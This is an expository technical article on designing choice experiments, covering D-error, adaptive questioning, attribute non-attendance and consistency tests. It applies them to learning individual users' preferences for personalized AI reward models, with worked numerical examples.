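A larger determinant means a smaller confidence region around the estimated weights. The root makes the D-error easier to interpret, because asking every question twice doubles the matrix, which multiplies the determinant by $2^k$ and halves the D-error. A design with twice the D-error of another therefore needs twice as many questions to reach the same overall precision. A design's efficiency relative to another is the other design's D-error divided by its own.

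Take another user, David, whose weights are 1 for short and 0.5 for plain. A combined design varies both attributes in both of its questions. It asks him to choose between a short technical response and a long plain one, with $d = (1,-1)$, and between a short plain response and a long technical one, with $d = (1,1)$. The utility differences are 0.5 and 1.5, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.235 and 0.149, and the information matrix is

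$$0.235\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}+0.149\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.384&-0.086\\-0.086&0.384\end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is 0.140. A one-at-a-time design compares short with long in the same style, with $d = (1,0)$, and plain with technical at the same length, with $d = (0,1)$. Its matrix has 0.197 and 0.235 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 0.046. The D-errors of the two designs are 2.67 and 4.65, so the one-at-a-time design needs about 1.7 times as many questions to reach the same D-error.

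If David answers each question ten times, the standard errors are about 0.52 for both weights in the combined design, compared with 0.71 for length and 0.65 for style in the one-at-a-time design. The combined design has smaller standard errors because every answer carries information about both attributes. Even so, 20 answers leave a lot of uncertainty about a weight of 0.5.

A determinant of zero means that no number of answers can separate the weights. Calculating it before the survey would reveal overlapping attributes such as "short" and "concise".

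### Why the best questions depend on the answers

Elena's weights are 3 for length and 1.5 for style. Like David, she cares twice as much about length as about style, but her choices are much more consistent. The table shows determinants, with D-errors in brackets. It also includes a mixed design, which takes one question from each of the other two designs.

| Design | Questions | David | Elena |
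|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Short technical or long plain; short plain or long technical | 0.140 (2.67) | 0.0065 (12.4) |
| One-at-a-time | Short or long; plain or technical | 0.046 (4.65) | 0.0067 (12.2) |
| Mixed | Short technical or long plain; plain or technical | 0.055 (4.26) | 0.022 (6.70) |

For Elena, the mixed design needs only a little over half as many questions as either of the other designs. It leaves out the choice between the short plain response and the long technical one, which provides almost no information because she picks the short one 99% of the time. For David, however, the mixed design needs 1.6 times as many questions as the combined one.

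Researchers therefore need some idea of the weights before they can choose good questions for estimating them. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* (Szinay, Cameron and colleagues, 2021) describes three approaches: assuming that all weights are zero, assuming fixed values, or using a Bayesian design, which represents uncertainty about the weights with a prior distribution. If all weights are zero, both options in every question are equally likely to be chosen, and the combined design is exactly twice as efficient as the one-at-a-time design. That result would be a reasonable guide for David but not for Elena.

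A Bayesian design maximizes the logarithm of the determinant, averaged over the prior. If a new user is equally likely to be like David or Elena, the mixed design is about 8% more efficient than the combined design on this criterion. It avoids the combined design's very poor result for Elena, though it is not the best design for David. The prior might come from a pilot survey, earlier users, or a language model.

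Even with a prior, there are usually too many possible designs to check them all. A common search method starts with random questions, changes one attribute level at a time, and keeps each change that improves the design. It can get stuck when no single change helps but a larger one would. Mao and Kessels instead use simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse design so that the search can continue. They compared the two methods in 144 simulated settings with equal computing time. Designs from the common method were on average 92.6% as efficient as those from simulated annealing, so they would need about 8% more answers. A bad guess about Elena's weights can reduce efficiency much more than this.

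### Balance, overlap and effort

Older designs often aim for simpler properties than a low D-error. In an orthogonal design, the levels of different attributes are uncorrelated. In a level-balanced design, each level of an attribute appears equally often. If responses can be short, medium or long and the medium length hardly ever appears, the estimate of its weight will be imprecise. Szinay and colleagues explain that efficient designs give up some of this regularity, allowing limited correlation between attributes, to get smaller standard errors.

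Utility balance means that the options in a question are about equally attractive, so $p$ is close to one half. It makes individual answers less predictable, but it cannot be the only aim. If every question were perfectly balanced, $\beta^{\top}d$ would always be zero, and so would the determinant. David would be indifferent every time, and his answers would be consistent with any weights in the ratio of two to one, including weights of zero. To learn how much he cares about length, a researcher must also ask some questions where he has a clear preference.

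Overlap means that an attribute has the same level in both options, as style does when David chooses between a short plain response and a long plain one. Such a question gives no direct information about the weight on style. However, Mao and Kessels point out that designs need overlap to estimate interactions, where the value of one attribute depends on another. Suppose David minds length only in technical responses. A researcher can find this out by asking him to compare short with long twice, once with two plain responses and once with two technical ones. The combined design has no overlap and could never reveal the interaction, however many times he answered its two questions. Its D-error is low only for a model that assumes there is no interaction.

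Overlap also makes questions easier. Mao and Kessels report that varying only some of the attributes in each task, called a partial-profile design, reduced dropout by 30% and increased the consistency of choices by 33% compared with varying all of them. The D-error usually doesn't include this benefit because it is calculated as if people answered every question equally carefully.

David has to weigh length against style in the combined design, while the one-at-a-time design lets him consider each attribute separately. If the harder questions made the spread of his errors about 1.4 times as large, the combined design would lose its whole advantage. This seems quite possible when he has to read a full AI response for each option.

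Szinay and colleagues recommend that surveys use fewer than ten attributes, typically five to seven, and cite 18 tasks per person as a feasible maximum. In their study of apps that help people stop smoking, five attributes gave 432 possible apps. They selected 96 of these, arranged them in 48 pairs, and divided the pairs into four surveys of 12 tasks, so each participant saw a quarter of the design. That works for estimating average preferences. A personalized reward model has to learn one user's weights from that user's answers, so the efficiency of each user's 12 questions matters much more.

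### D-optimal questions for reward models

Developers of reward models face the same choice when they have many unlabelled pairs of responses and can afford to label only some. A D-optimal selection is the one with the largest determinant. To find the next question, they don't need to recalculate the whole determinant for each candidate, because adding a question with difference $d$ multiplies it by

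$$1 + p(1-p)\,d^{\top}I^{-1}d$$

The term $d^{\top}I^{-1}d$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the difference in reward between the two responses. The D-optimal rule multiplies this uncertainty by $p(1-p)$ and picks the pair with the highest product.

Shen and colleagues tested this approach with features from the last hidden layer of a neural reward model, whose reward is a weighted sum of those features, as in a choice model. They compared eight selection rules on prompts from Anthropic's datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue, using responses from three language models. Some of the other rules use only part of the D-optimal criterion. Entropy sampling uses only utility balance, picking the pairs whose predicted choice probability is closest to one half. Another rule maximizes the determinant without the factor $p(1-p)$, so it selects varied pairs regardless of how predictable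 the choices are.

D-optimal selection and a version that also counts the information from earlier labels gave the best and most stable results. They ranked responses more accurately with the same number of labels, and worked better when the developers retrained the model after small batches. But the labels came from existing reward models, so the experiment leaves out the main drawback of efficient questions, which is that people need more effort to compare similar long texts and get tired.

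In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) choose all questions before collecting any answers. Their criterion has no factor $p(1-p)$, so for pairs it selects the same questions as a choice experiment designed with zero weights. Developers can prepare the questions in advance, but the method has the same weakness as the zero-weight design for Elena.

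When several annotators are available, developers can also choose who answers. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) assumes that all annotators share one set of weights but differ in consistency, which may vary by topic. An annotator with scale $\mu$ contributes information in proportion to $\mu^2p(1-p)$. The paper proves that the most consistent annotator is not always the most informative.

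To see why, suppose two annotators share David's weights, but one has a scale of 1 and the other, who is more consistent, has a scale of 3. On the close question, short technical against long plain, the consistent annotator's answers are far more informative (1.34 against 0.235). But on short plain against long technical, the less consistent annotator's answers are more informative (0.149 against 0.098). The consistent annotator nearly always picks the short plain response, which shows that it is better but not by how much. The other annotator sometimes picks the long technical response, which helps show the size of the difference.

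In one simulation, Liu and colleagues estimated five weights from 1,000 labels. The determinant of the estimates' covariance matrix was about 34,000 times as large with random selection as it was when pairs and annotators were chosen together. The fifth root of that ratio is about 8, so random selection would need roughly eight times as many labels to match the precision of choosing both. Choosing only the pairs would need about 1.5 times as many.

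The gains were much smaller on PRISM, where the researchers used 5,000 labels to train a reward model and then had it pick the best of two to four responses. With labels collected in batches of 50, the responses it picked had an average human score of 69.7 when the method selected both pairs and annotators, 68.4 when it selected only pairs, and 68.7 when it selected at random. Choosing efficient pairs alone therefore did not improve the responses that users would see. Choosing annotators is not an option for a model personalized to David, because the labels must come from him.

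In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) found another limitation of D-optimal selection, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. They trained a linear reward model on fixed features from a language model, adding 50 labels per round, and measured how often it predicted the preferred response. D-optimal selection did well early but then stalled. Choosing the pairs with the smallest predicted difference in reward started slowly and caught up later. Zhao and Jun say the D-optimal design stalled because it was non-adaptive and ignored the labels. That explanation is doubtful, because their formula for the design uses the current weight estimate, which depends on the labels.

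Zhao and Jun's more general argument is stronger. Predicting which response someone will choose only requires knowing which has the higher reward. Suppose the model estimates David's utility difference at 1.5 for one pair, give or take 1, and at 0.5 for another, give or take 0.7. The first estimate is less precise, but it is the only one that shows which response he prefers. Their rule therefore subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the width of the uncertainty. It predicted preferences best throughout their experiment. Its advantage over D-optimal selection was smaller when they used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses.

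The right criterion depends on how the developer will use the answers. D-error is suitable if a user will inspect the weights or if the model must handle new kinds of responses. If the model only has to choose between responses much like those in the questions, extra precision about pairs with an obvious winner does not help it choose.

### PReF: adaptive conjoint for one user

In adaptive conjoint analysis, each answer helps determine the next question. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* applies this idea to AI responses with a system called PReF. Each user has personal weights on the same few base functions, which take the place of attributes. To learn the base functions, PReF needs many users' judgments of the same pairs of responses. It puts these judgments in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair, then uses matrix factorization to find a few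 patterns that reproduce most of the table. Maximum-likelihood training then refines the functions and weights together.

For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and PReF estimates only the weights. After each answer, it refits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, then looks for the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, $d^{\top}I^{-1}d$. The penalty adds a constant to the diagonal of $I$, so the inverse exists even before the first answer. The researchers say that 10 to 20 questions are enough. This is plausible because they used only six or eight base functions. In contrast, a model trained on a single user's answers needed more than 500 comparisons.

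PReF's rule can favour questions with predictable answers because, unlike the D-optimal rule, it does not multiply the uncertainty by $p(1-p)$ for the next question. Suppose Elena's weights were known and only the two questions in the combined design were available. In the long run, PReF's rule would select the choice between short plain and long technical about 14 times as often as the other question, although she gives the same answer to it 99% of the time. The D-optimal rule would select both equally often. The problem should be smaller for users with weaker preferences, whose answers are less predictable.

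In Liu and colleagues' PRISM experiment, APO, an earlier method with the same rule, led to responses with an average score of 66.2, below the 68.7 for random selection. The model in that experiment had 3,072 features, so the result may not carry over to PReF's handful of base functions.

With simulated users, PReF's rule needed 15 questions to reach an accuracy that took more than 40 randomly selected ones. GPT-4o simulated the users, each with two traits, such as a preference for concise and formal responses. After 20 answers, these users preferred PReF's responses to unpersonalized ones 85% of the time. They preferred those of VPL, which encodes the user's answers with a neural network, 80% of the time, but after five answers VPL was about as good as PReF.

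The researchers also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF chose the first 15 comparisons to learn the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one response was GPT-4o's normal answer and the other was a revision that PReF had selected for that volunteer. The personalized responses won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). In a breakdown of 25 participants, some almost always preferred the personalized response, while others were close to indifferent.

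This is encouraging, especially since the base functions came entirely from GPT-4o's simulated users. But the comparison cannot show how much of the 67% came from personalization, because all the personalized responses were revisions and all the normal answers were first drafts. Volunteers may have liked certain revisions for reasons they all shared. Giving each volunteer some revisions selected for another volunteer would separate the two effects. The experiment also had no group that answered random questions, so the evidence that adaptive questions save effort comes only from simulated users.

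### When adaptive questions cause bias

Adaptive questions can bias the results because earlier answers, including their random errors, affect what the person sees next. For example, an interviewer might ask 1,000 users with exactly David's weights to choose between a short and a long response, then ask a similar question only of those who pick the long one, to make sure.

Out of 1,000 users, an average of 731 pick the short response the first time and are not asked again. Of the other 269, 197 pick the short response the second time and 72 pick the long one again. If an analyst calculates the share of short choices for each user and then averages the shares, the result is 83%, although the true probability is 73%. Adding more users would not remove the error, because it arises from asking a second time only when the first answer was "long".

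Maximum-likelihood estimation of the shared weight gives the right result here. It counts 928 short choices out of 1,269 answers, which is 73%. More generally, the probability of an entire interview is

$$\prod_t P(q_t \mid \text{earlier questions and answers})\;P(y_t \mid q_t, \beta)$$

where $q_t$ is the question and $y_t$ the answer. The rule for choosing questions affects only the first factor, which does not contain the weights. It therefore makes no difference to which weights maximize the product. For the same reason, a Bayesian analysis needs no correction for the choice of questions if its prior and choice model are right.

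This argument depends on two conditions that a language-model interviewer could easily violate. First, the analysis must include everything that influenced the choice of questions. Suppose the interviewer asks about technical language only when users mention that they work in science. A hierarchical model fitted to the choices without the conversation will estimate everyone's taste for technical language from the scientists' answers. Second, the errors in different answers must be independent. If David dislikes the tone of one response for a reason outside the model, and the interviewer keeps using that response in later questions, his repeated rejections will look like new evidence about length or style.

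Even when both conditions hold, the estimates from a short interview can be far off. If David answers five short-or-long questions, there is a 21% chance that he picks the short response every time. If he does, the maximum-likelihood weight is infinite. A prior or a penalty like PReF's prevents this by pulling the estimate towards more plausible values.

It is also harder to say how precise the estimates are. Liu and colleagues prove that with their adaptive rule, the errors approach a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the information matrix, but this is a large-sample result, and 15 answers is a small sample. Zhao and Jun's confidence bound requires questions chosen without looking at the answers, so one of their algorithms asks all its selected questions again before making the final estimate, which few users would put up with. Developers can instead simulate users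 with known weights, run the same interview on them, and check how close the estimates come to those weights.

### Scoring a language model's questions afterwards

A developer can measure the efficiency of a set of questions after a language model has chosen them. The developer codes both options in each question, estimates the user's weights from all the answers, and calculates the D-error. They then search for the design with the lowest D-error, using the same attributes, levels and number of tasks, and compare the two D-errors.

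Suppose a language model asks David two versions of a question comparing short with long text, then one comparing plain with technical text, and then one comparing short plain text with long technical text. These four questions have a D-error of 2.32. The best four questions are the two from the combined design, each asked twice with different texts, and their D-error is 1.34. The language model's questions are 58% as efficient, so it would need about seven of them to match the best four.

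This comparison puts the language model at a slight disadvantage, because the optimized design uses weights that nobody knew when the interview began. A better benchmark is a Bayesian design based on the information available at the start, scored with the same final weights. The developer should also repeat the calculation over the range of weights that fit the user's answers. With so few answers, a single estimate could make a good set of questions look bad or a bad set look good, as the difference between David and Elena shows.

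In the related OPEN experiment, pairs chosen by information gain led to better predictions than pairs chosen by GPT-4. The ratio of D-errors would show how many of GPT-4's questions it takes to match one optimized question, which a difference in prediction accuracy does not. But D-error covers only choices between coded options. If David tells the interviewer that he can't stand jargon, his comment does not change the score, even if it reveals more about his taste than several choices would.

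## When people ignore some of the attributes

Researchers calculate the D-error as if people considered every coded difference between two options. But someone comparing two long responses may look only at length, without considering style. This is called attribute non-attendance. Researchers then can't use a question that varies style to learn how much that user values it, however efficient the design.

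Non-attendance can badly distort estimated trade-offs. Suppose all users of an assistant have Ana's weights, so each extra word lowers their utility by 0.012 and a plain style adds 0.4. They would accept about 33 extra words to get a plain response. But in a survey, half of them don't notice length. The developer asks everyone to choose between two responses that differ only by 100 words, and between two that differ only in style. Users who notice length pick the shorter response 77% of the time and the others pick it 50% of the time, so its overall share is 63%. A single logit model fitted to these answers gives a weight of 0.0055 per word instead of 0.012. The weight on style is still 0.4, so users seem willing to accept about 73 extra words for a plain response.

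The figure of 73 words is not correct for any user, but the right correction depends on why half of the users ignored length. If those users would mind long responses in real use, 33 words is correct for everyone. If they really don't care about length, 33 words is correct only for the other half, and the users who ignored length would accept any number.

### Asking people what they ignored

The simplest way to detect non-attendance is to ask people which attributes they ignored. Analysts then set the weights on those attributes to zero. In *Stated Choice design comparison in a developing country*, Iles and Rose (2014) call this approach stated non-attendance and distinguish it from inferred non-attendance, which analysts estimate from the choices themselves. They consider the evidence inconclusive about which is better.

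Someone who says they ignored the price may mean that it mattered less than everything else, so such statements are hard to take literally. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013), in *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, asked people why they had ignored attributes and concluded that setting the weights of those attributes to zero is inappropriate. *Mode and Frame Matter* found that reported non-attendance also differs between survey modes.

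People's statements about which attributes they ignored are still useful as evidence. In *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013) studied how doctors choose medicines. Their model allowed a doctor who reported ignoring an attribute to have a higher probability of actually ignoring it, and they estimated the size of the difference from the doctors' choices. They found that the reports were a useful indicator of non-attendance. A language-model interviewer could easily ask the same question and treat the answer in the same way.

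### Inferring non-attendance from choices

Analysts usually infer non-attendance with a latent class model, which groups people by the attributes they consider. Nobody observes which class a person belongs to. With $K$ attributes, there are $2^K$ possible classes. For length and style there are four: people who consider both, only length, only style, or neither.

All classes share the same weights, except that a class has a weight of zero on each attribute it ignores. If the shared weights are 1.2 for short and 0.4 for plain, the class that ignores style has the weights 1.2 and 0. The probability of person $n$'s whole series of $T$ choices is

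$$P(y_{n1},\dots,y_{nT}) = \sum_{c=1}^{2^K} \pi_c \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_{nt} \mid \beta_c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of people in class $c$ and $\beta_c$ is that class's list of weights. The analyst finds the shares and shared weights that make everyone's choices as probable as possible. The share of people who ignore style is then the sum of $\pi_c$ over all classes with a zero weight on style.

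The number of classes grows quickly with the number of attributes, so researchers use different methods to limit how many shares they estimate. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) has six attributes and therefore 64 classes. Instead of estimating 63 shares, it estimates one attendance probability per attribute and multiplies these together to get the class shares. If 80% of people consider length and 60% consider style, for example, 48% consider both and 8% consider neither. This assumes that ignoring one attribute is unrelated to ignoring another, which is doubtful for people in a hurry. The alternative is to add classes in steps and drop the small ones.

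The formula also assumes that a person stays in the same class for all $T$ tasks. *Lost in the crowd?* (Spinks and Mortimer, 2016) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 university staff and doctoral students as they chose between medicines. For most participants, the proportion of attributes they looked at varied from task to task. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a person may read the first few options carefully and then start to skim.

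### Ignored, or just unimportant?

Latent class models often find high rates of non-attendance. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, a study of the Chinese public, only 9% of people considered all four attributes and 73% ignored the price. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that such models are likely to confound non-attendance with ordinary differences in taste. Each weight can only be zero or a single value shared by everyone who considers the attribute, so the model cannot represent people who care about it only a little.

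Suppose the shared weight on plain style is 1.2, but a user called Farah has a weight of 0.3. When two responses differ only in style, she picks the plain one 57% of the time. The model predicts 77% for people who consider style and 50% for people who ignore it, so her choices fit non-attendance better. If the odds start even and she answers 50 such questions at her usual rate, the model's odds that she ignores style will be about 57 to 1. More answers would push the odds further toward this wrong conclusion. The same error would occur for anyone with a weight between zero and about 0.58.

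Arora and colleagues dealt with this by letting the weights vary within each class. If $a_c$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which attributes class $c$ considers, the probability of a person's choices becomes

$$\sum_{c} \pi_c \int \prod_{t} P(y_{nt} \mid a_c \circ \beta)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta$$

where $a_c \circ \beta$ multiplies each weight by its one or zero, and $f$ describes how tastes vary across people. Farah can now have a small weight and still belong to a class that considers style.

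They applied both models to the choices of 202 health extension workers, who provide basic care in Ethiopian communities. Each worker completed seven tasks, choosing each time between two possible jobs and staying in their current one.

| Attribute of the job | Ignored, simpler model | Ignored, model with varying tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 100% | 0% |
| Workload | 83% | 68% |
| Effect on community health | 72% | 0% |
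| Quality of the facility | 70% | 0% |
| Training | 48% | 0% |
| Management | 22% | 0% |

Non-attendance almost disappeared once tastes could vary. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model fits better, rose from −1,248.6 to −1,170.1. A model with varying tastes and no non-attendance reached −1,176.6, so most of the improvement came from letting tastes vary. The remaining improvement is statistically significant, but the 68% estimate for workload is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% interval from about 23% to 94%.

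The salary result may have a different cause. On average, the workers seemed to prefer a salary 20% below average to an average one. Arora and colleagues suspect that some people took "20%" to mean 20% more. This probable misreading appeared as universal non-attendance in the simpler model and as a strange preference in the flexible one. A language model that words its questions badly could cause the same problem, and neither choice model would reveal it.

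Even the flexible model assumes that tastes follow particular distributions, mostly normal ones. If many people have weak preferences and a few have very strong ones, adding a group with a weight of zero may improve the fit just by correcting the shape of the distribution. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (Vij and Krueger, 2017) avoids this problem by estimating the shape from the data. Its model of travel in the San Francisco area allowed four different weights for each kind of travel time. Only waiting time had a group with a weight of zero, which made up 23% of travellers. The 11% of travellers least sensitive to walking time would still pay about 70 cents to avoid an hour of it.

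Vij and Krueger had constrained their model so that nobody could like spending time travelling. When they removed this constraint, the 23% seemed to enjoy waiting slightly, and their weight on waiting time was statistically different from zero. The conclusion that these travellers ignored waiting time therefore depends on assuming that people could not enjoy it.

Hess and colleagues convincingly criticize the simpler model, and both of these studies support their argument. But a better model of taste can only show more accurately whose weights are zero, not why, because a person who never noticed an attribute would make the same choices as one who considered it and didn't care. To tell them apart, researchers need other evidence, such as reading times, or an experiment that changes how noticeable the attribute is.

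### Overlap, colour and reminders

If people ignore attributes because the questions are too hard, they should ignore fewer when the questions are easier. Iles and Rose asked villagers in northern India where they would go for treatment of a fever, and randomly assigned them to an efficient or an orthogonal design. Among illiterate people who had recently had a fever, an estimated 69% ignored nothing with the efficient design, compared with 93% with the orthogonal one. Among literate people, the shares were 86% and 96%. The efficient design therefore seems to have led more people to ignore attributes, although a study in New Zealand found the opposite.

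Overlap between the options may also lead people to consider more attributes. Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018) explain in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity* that overlap sometimes removes the difference in the attribute a person cares about most. Someone who normally chooses the shorter response without reading further has to look at something else when both are equally long.

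Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, tested overlap with 1,432 Australians. Each participant made 21 choices between health states described by the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire with five attributes, such as mobility and pain. They compared eight designs. Each of four methods produced one design without overlap and one with overlap on two attributes. They estimated attendance to the attributes with a latent class model, assuming that everyone has the same tastes.

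| Design method | Considered everything: no overlap | With overlap | Ignored everything: no overlap | With overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 28.4% | 30.8% | 15.0% | 21.5% |
| Ngene software | 24.6% | 54.2% | 8.5% | 22.9% |
| SAS software | 22.3% | 49.4% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Bayesian, in R | 22.6% | 28.2% | 17.8% | 14.1% |

With every method, overlap increased the share of people who attended to all the attributes, by between 2.4 and 29.6 percentage points. With three of the methods, it also increased the share who apparently ignored all of them. Some of the gain in attendance may come from better measurement. When the most important attribute is the same in both options, a weak preference on another attribute has more influence on the choice, so the model is less likely to estimate that preference as zero.

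The people who apparently ignored everything did show signs of carelessness. They took a median of 3.2 minutes over the 21 choices, against 6.3 minutes for those who considered everything. They were also more likely to choose the option on the same side of the screen every time (3.9% against 0.4%). Yet 55.6% of those who answered the question said they had considered the entire description. Some of them may have been mistaken, and the model may have misclassified others. Jiang and colleagues accept that their model may count people with weak preferences as non-attenders, so the true rates of non-attendance are probably lower than it estimates.

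Colour can help people find the differences between options. *Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-Attendance*, by Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, reports a related experiment that used the same questionnaire and a model that allowed tastes to vary. On average, people considered two of the five attributes in the basic version, three with either overlap or colour coding, and four with both. One of Jonker and colleagues' colour schemes used darker shades of purple for worse levels.

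A reminder to consider every attribute may also have some effect. In *Would a simple attention-reminder in discrete choice experiments affect heuristics*, Kassie, Zeleke and colleagues (2022) asked 960 Ethiopian farm households to choose between livestock markets with different facilities. Halfway through, interviewers told them that some earlier respondents had ignored some of the services, and that the researchers expected people to consider them all. The estimated share of households considering every attribute rose from 6.3% to 18.0%. Because every household heard the reminder, practice could explain some of the increase. The amounts households would pay hardly changed for most facilities.

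Overlap is the easiest of these remedies to use with AI responses, because a language model can write two responses that differ in only a few ways. Highlighting the differences is riskier because it makes the survey less like normal use, where people have to notice for themselves that a response cites a source.

### Why one person's answers are not enough

These studies estimate how common non-attendance is in a population. Personalizing a reward model would require knowing whether an individual user ignores an attribute, which takes far more answers than any user will give.

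Consider Farah's weight of 0.3 on plain style again. In the best case, this weight is the only unknown, and both responses in every question are about equally attractive to her. Each answer then provides 0.25 units of information, and $n$ answers give a standard error of $1/\sqrt{0.25\,n}$. For 0.3 to be two standard errors from zero, the standard error must be 0.15, so

$$n = \frac{1}{0.25 \times 0.15^2} \approx 178$$

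Even 178 answers would often be too few. Estimates vary around the true value of 0.3, so about half would still be less than two standard errors from zero. Farah would need to answer about 358 questions to have an 80% chance of passing this test. An estimate has to reach about 0.9 to pass with 20 answers, and about 1.3 with 10.

Information from other users doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer knows that 30% of users ignore style and that the rest all give it a weight of 0.3. Farah answers ten questions about style and picks the plain response six times. The probability that she considers style rises only from 70% to 74%. If she had picked the plain response all ten times, it would have risen to 90%.

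Jiang and colleagues suggest that researchers exclude from the analysis anyone who ignored every attribute. That can make sense in a population survey, but an assistant still has to answer a user whose choices look random. The best a developer can do for such a user is to rely mostly on the population prior and report the uncertainty.

### Three ways to miss a preference about AI responses

When a language model conducts the interview, an attribute's weight can be close to zero for reasons unrelated to the user's taste. The user may not notice the attribute in a long text, the model may never ask about it, or the predictor may not use what the user said. Developers need a separate test for each of these failures, and they can run all three tests without diagnosing individual users.

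**The user does not notice the attribute.** Spinks and Mortimer showed people between three and eight attributes of each medicine, and the number of attributes was the strongest predictor of how many they never looked at. Users probably miss more attributes in AI responses, because the attributes are spread through paragraphs instead of shown in labelled boxes.

To test whether users overlook an attribute or don't care about it, a developer can vary only that attribute. Partial-profile designs do something similar. For example, *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* covers 14 attributes by showing four in each task. In the developer's test, the two responses would be the same except that one gives its sources. Half of the users see only the pair, and the other half also see a note that points out the difference. If 50% of the first group and 75% of the second chose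 the response with sources, this would suggest that many users value sources but overlook them. If the share were about 50% in both groups, users would probably not care about sources.

About 28 answers per group would suffice to detect a difference of this size at two standard errors. That is too many questions on one attribute for a single user, but 56 users could answer one each. The note might also make people think they are supposed to prefer sources. Developers could check for this by pointing out a difference that should not matter to anyone, such as a slightly different font, and seeing whether the choices change.

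If users do overlook sources, the developer has to decide what the reward model is for. If it is meant to predict which response people will pick in normal use, its weight on sources should be close to zero. If it is meant to favor the response people would want after a careful look, the weight should come from the group that saw the note.

In a system like OPEN, where every weight has a prior centred on zero, an attribute that no question covers keeps an estimated weight of zero. The person may look indifferent to that attribute, but the uncertainty in the estimate shows whether the interview tested it. If the prior standard deviation is 1, it stays at 1 when the interview never varies the attribute, whereas it would fall to about 0.53 after ten closely balanced questions about it. An estimate near zero after those ten questions means that a strong preference is unlikely.

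A developer can audit coverage by counting how many questions varied each attribute. OPEN has ten features and shows two per option, so it needs at least three questions to cover them all. When the interviewer asks open questions, someone has to read the transcript and code which attributes came up. The count can be misleading if two attributes always change together, so the developer should also check that the information matrix's determinant is above zero. An audit can't detect attributes that are missing from the developer's list.

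**The predictor does not use the answer.** To check whether a system like GATE uses a particular answer to predict the user's choices, the developer can delete that answer from the transcript and rerun the prediction.

A choice model can show how much the prediction should change. In the earlier population, where 80% of people like short responses and 20% like long ones, a new user who has chosen the long response three times should have a 72% probability of choosing it again. With only two of those answers, the probability should be 63%. If a language model predicts 72% in both cases, it is probably not using the third answer properly.

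Deleting an answer may also have no effect because the user said the same thing elsewhere. The developer should delete all the answers on the same subject, or reverse them, so that "I can't stand jargon" becomes "I like technical terms". Language models can also give slightly different predictions each time, so the developer needs to repeat the runs and compare the change in the prediction with the effect of deleting something irrelevant. A change in the right direction shows that the answer influenced the prediction, but the developer needs the user's real choices to check whether the influence was the right size.

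### Features without names

All of this assumes that the attributes have names, but many personalized reward models, including PReF, learn their features from data. In these models, a weight of zero on a feature does not mean that the user ignored an attribute.

The reason is that the same rewards can come from many different sets of features. Let $\phi$ be the list of features, $w$ the user's weights, and $A$ any invertible matrix, which means that its mixing of the features can be undone. Then

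$$w^{\top}\phi = (A^{-\top}w)^{\top}(A\phi)$$

The mixed features $A\phi$ with the weights $A^{-\top}w$ give every response exactly the same reward as before. They fit every choice equally well, so no number of answers can show which set is the right one. For example, "short" and "plain" can be replaced by their sum and their difference:

| User | Short | Plain | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
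| Ignores style | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Values both equally | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

On the mixed features, the user who ignores style has no zero weights, and the user who values both attributes has one. When the attributes are named, the original features are preferable because people can say what "short" and "plain" mean. Learned features have no such meaning. PReF's penalty on large weights doesn't favor one set of features over another either, because rotating the features and weights together leaves the size of the weight vector unchanged.

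The predicted difference in reward between two particular texts does not depend on the choice of features. A developer can therefore rewrite a response in a plainer style, check that nothing else has changed, and calculate the change in each user's predicted reward. If the reward barely changes for any user, the learned features probably do not represent style. If it changes for most users but not for Farah, the model predicts that she is indifferent to style, and the coverage audit can show whether her answers contain any evidence for that prediction.

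## Repeated questions, dominated options and other consistency tests

A user's answers can be consistent or contradictory whether or not she reads every attribute, so researchers test for contradictions separately. Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019), in *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, developed a program with six such tests and invited researchers who had published choice experiments to run it on their own data. Twenty-one researchers sent results from 55 data sets. In 51 of these, they could run at least two tests, sometimes without having planned for any. Failures were most common in the repeat test, which asks the same question twice.

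A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would fail by chance. Choices are partly random, so even someone with firm tastes can fail a test that someone choosing by coin toss passes. The table compares a coin tosser with Ana, whose weights are 1.2 for short and 0.4 for plain, and Elena, whose weights are 3 and 1.5.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Coin tosser fails | Ana fails | Elena fails |
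|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Giving different answers when asked twice to choose between short technical and long plain | 50% | 43% | 30% |
| Dominated option | Picking long technical over short plain | 50% | 17% | 1% |
| Monotonicity across tasks | Picking 60 technical words over 160 plain words, but not over 260 plain words | 25% | 8% | 1% |
| Transitivity | Going round in a circle with short plain, short technical and long plain | 25% | 19% | 6% |
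| Same side | Picking the response on the same side of the screen ten times out of ten | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One attribute | Picking the shorter response ten times out of ten, when style varies too | 0.1% | 6% | 35% |

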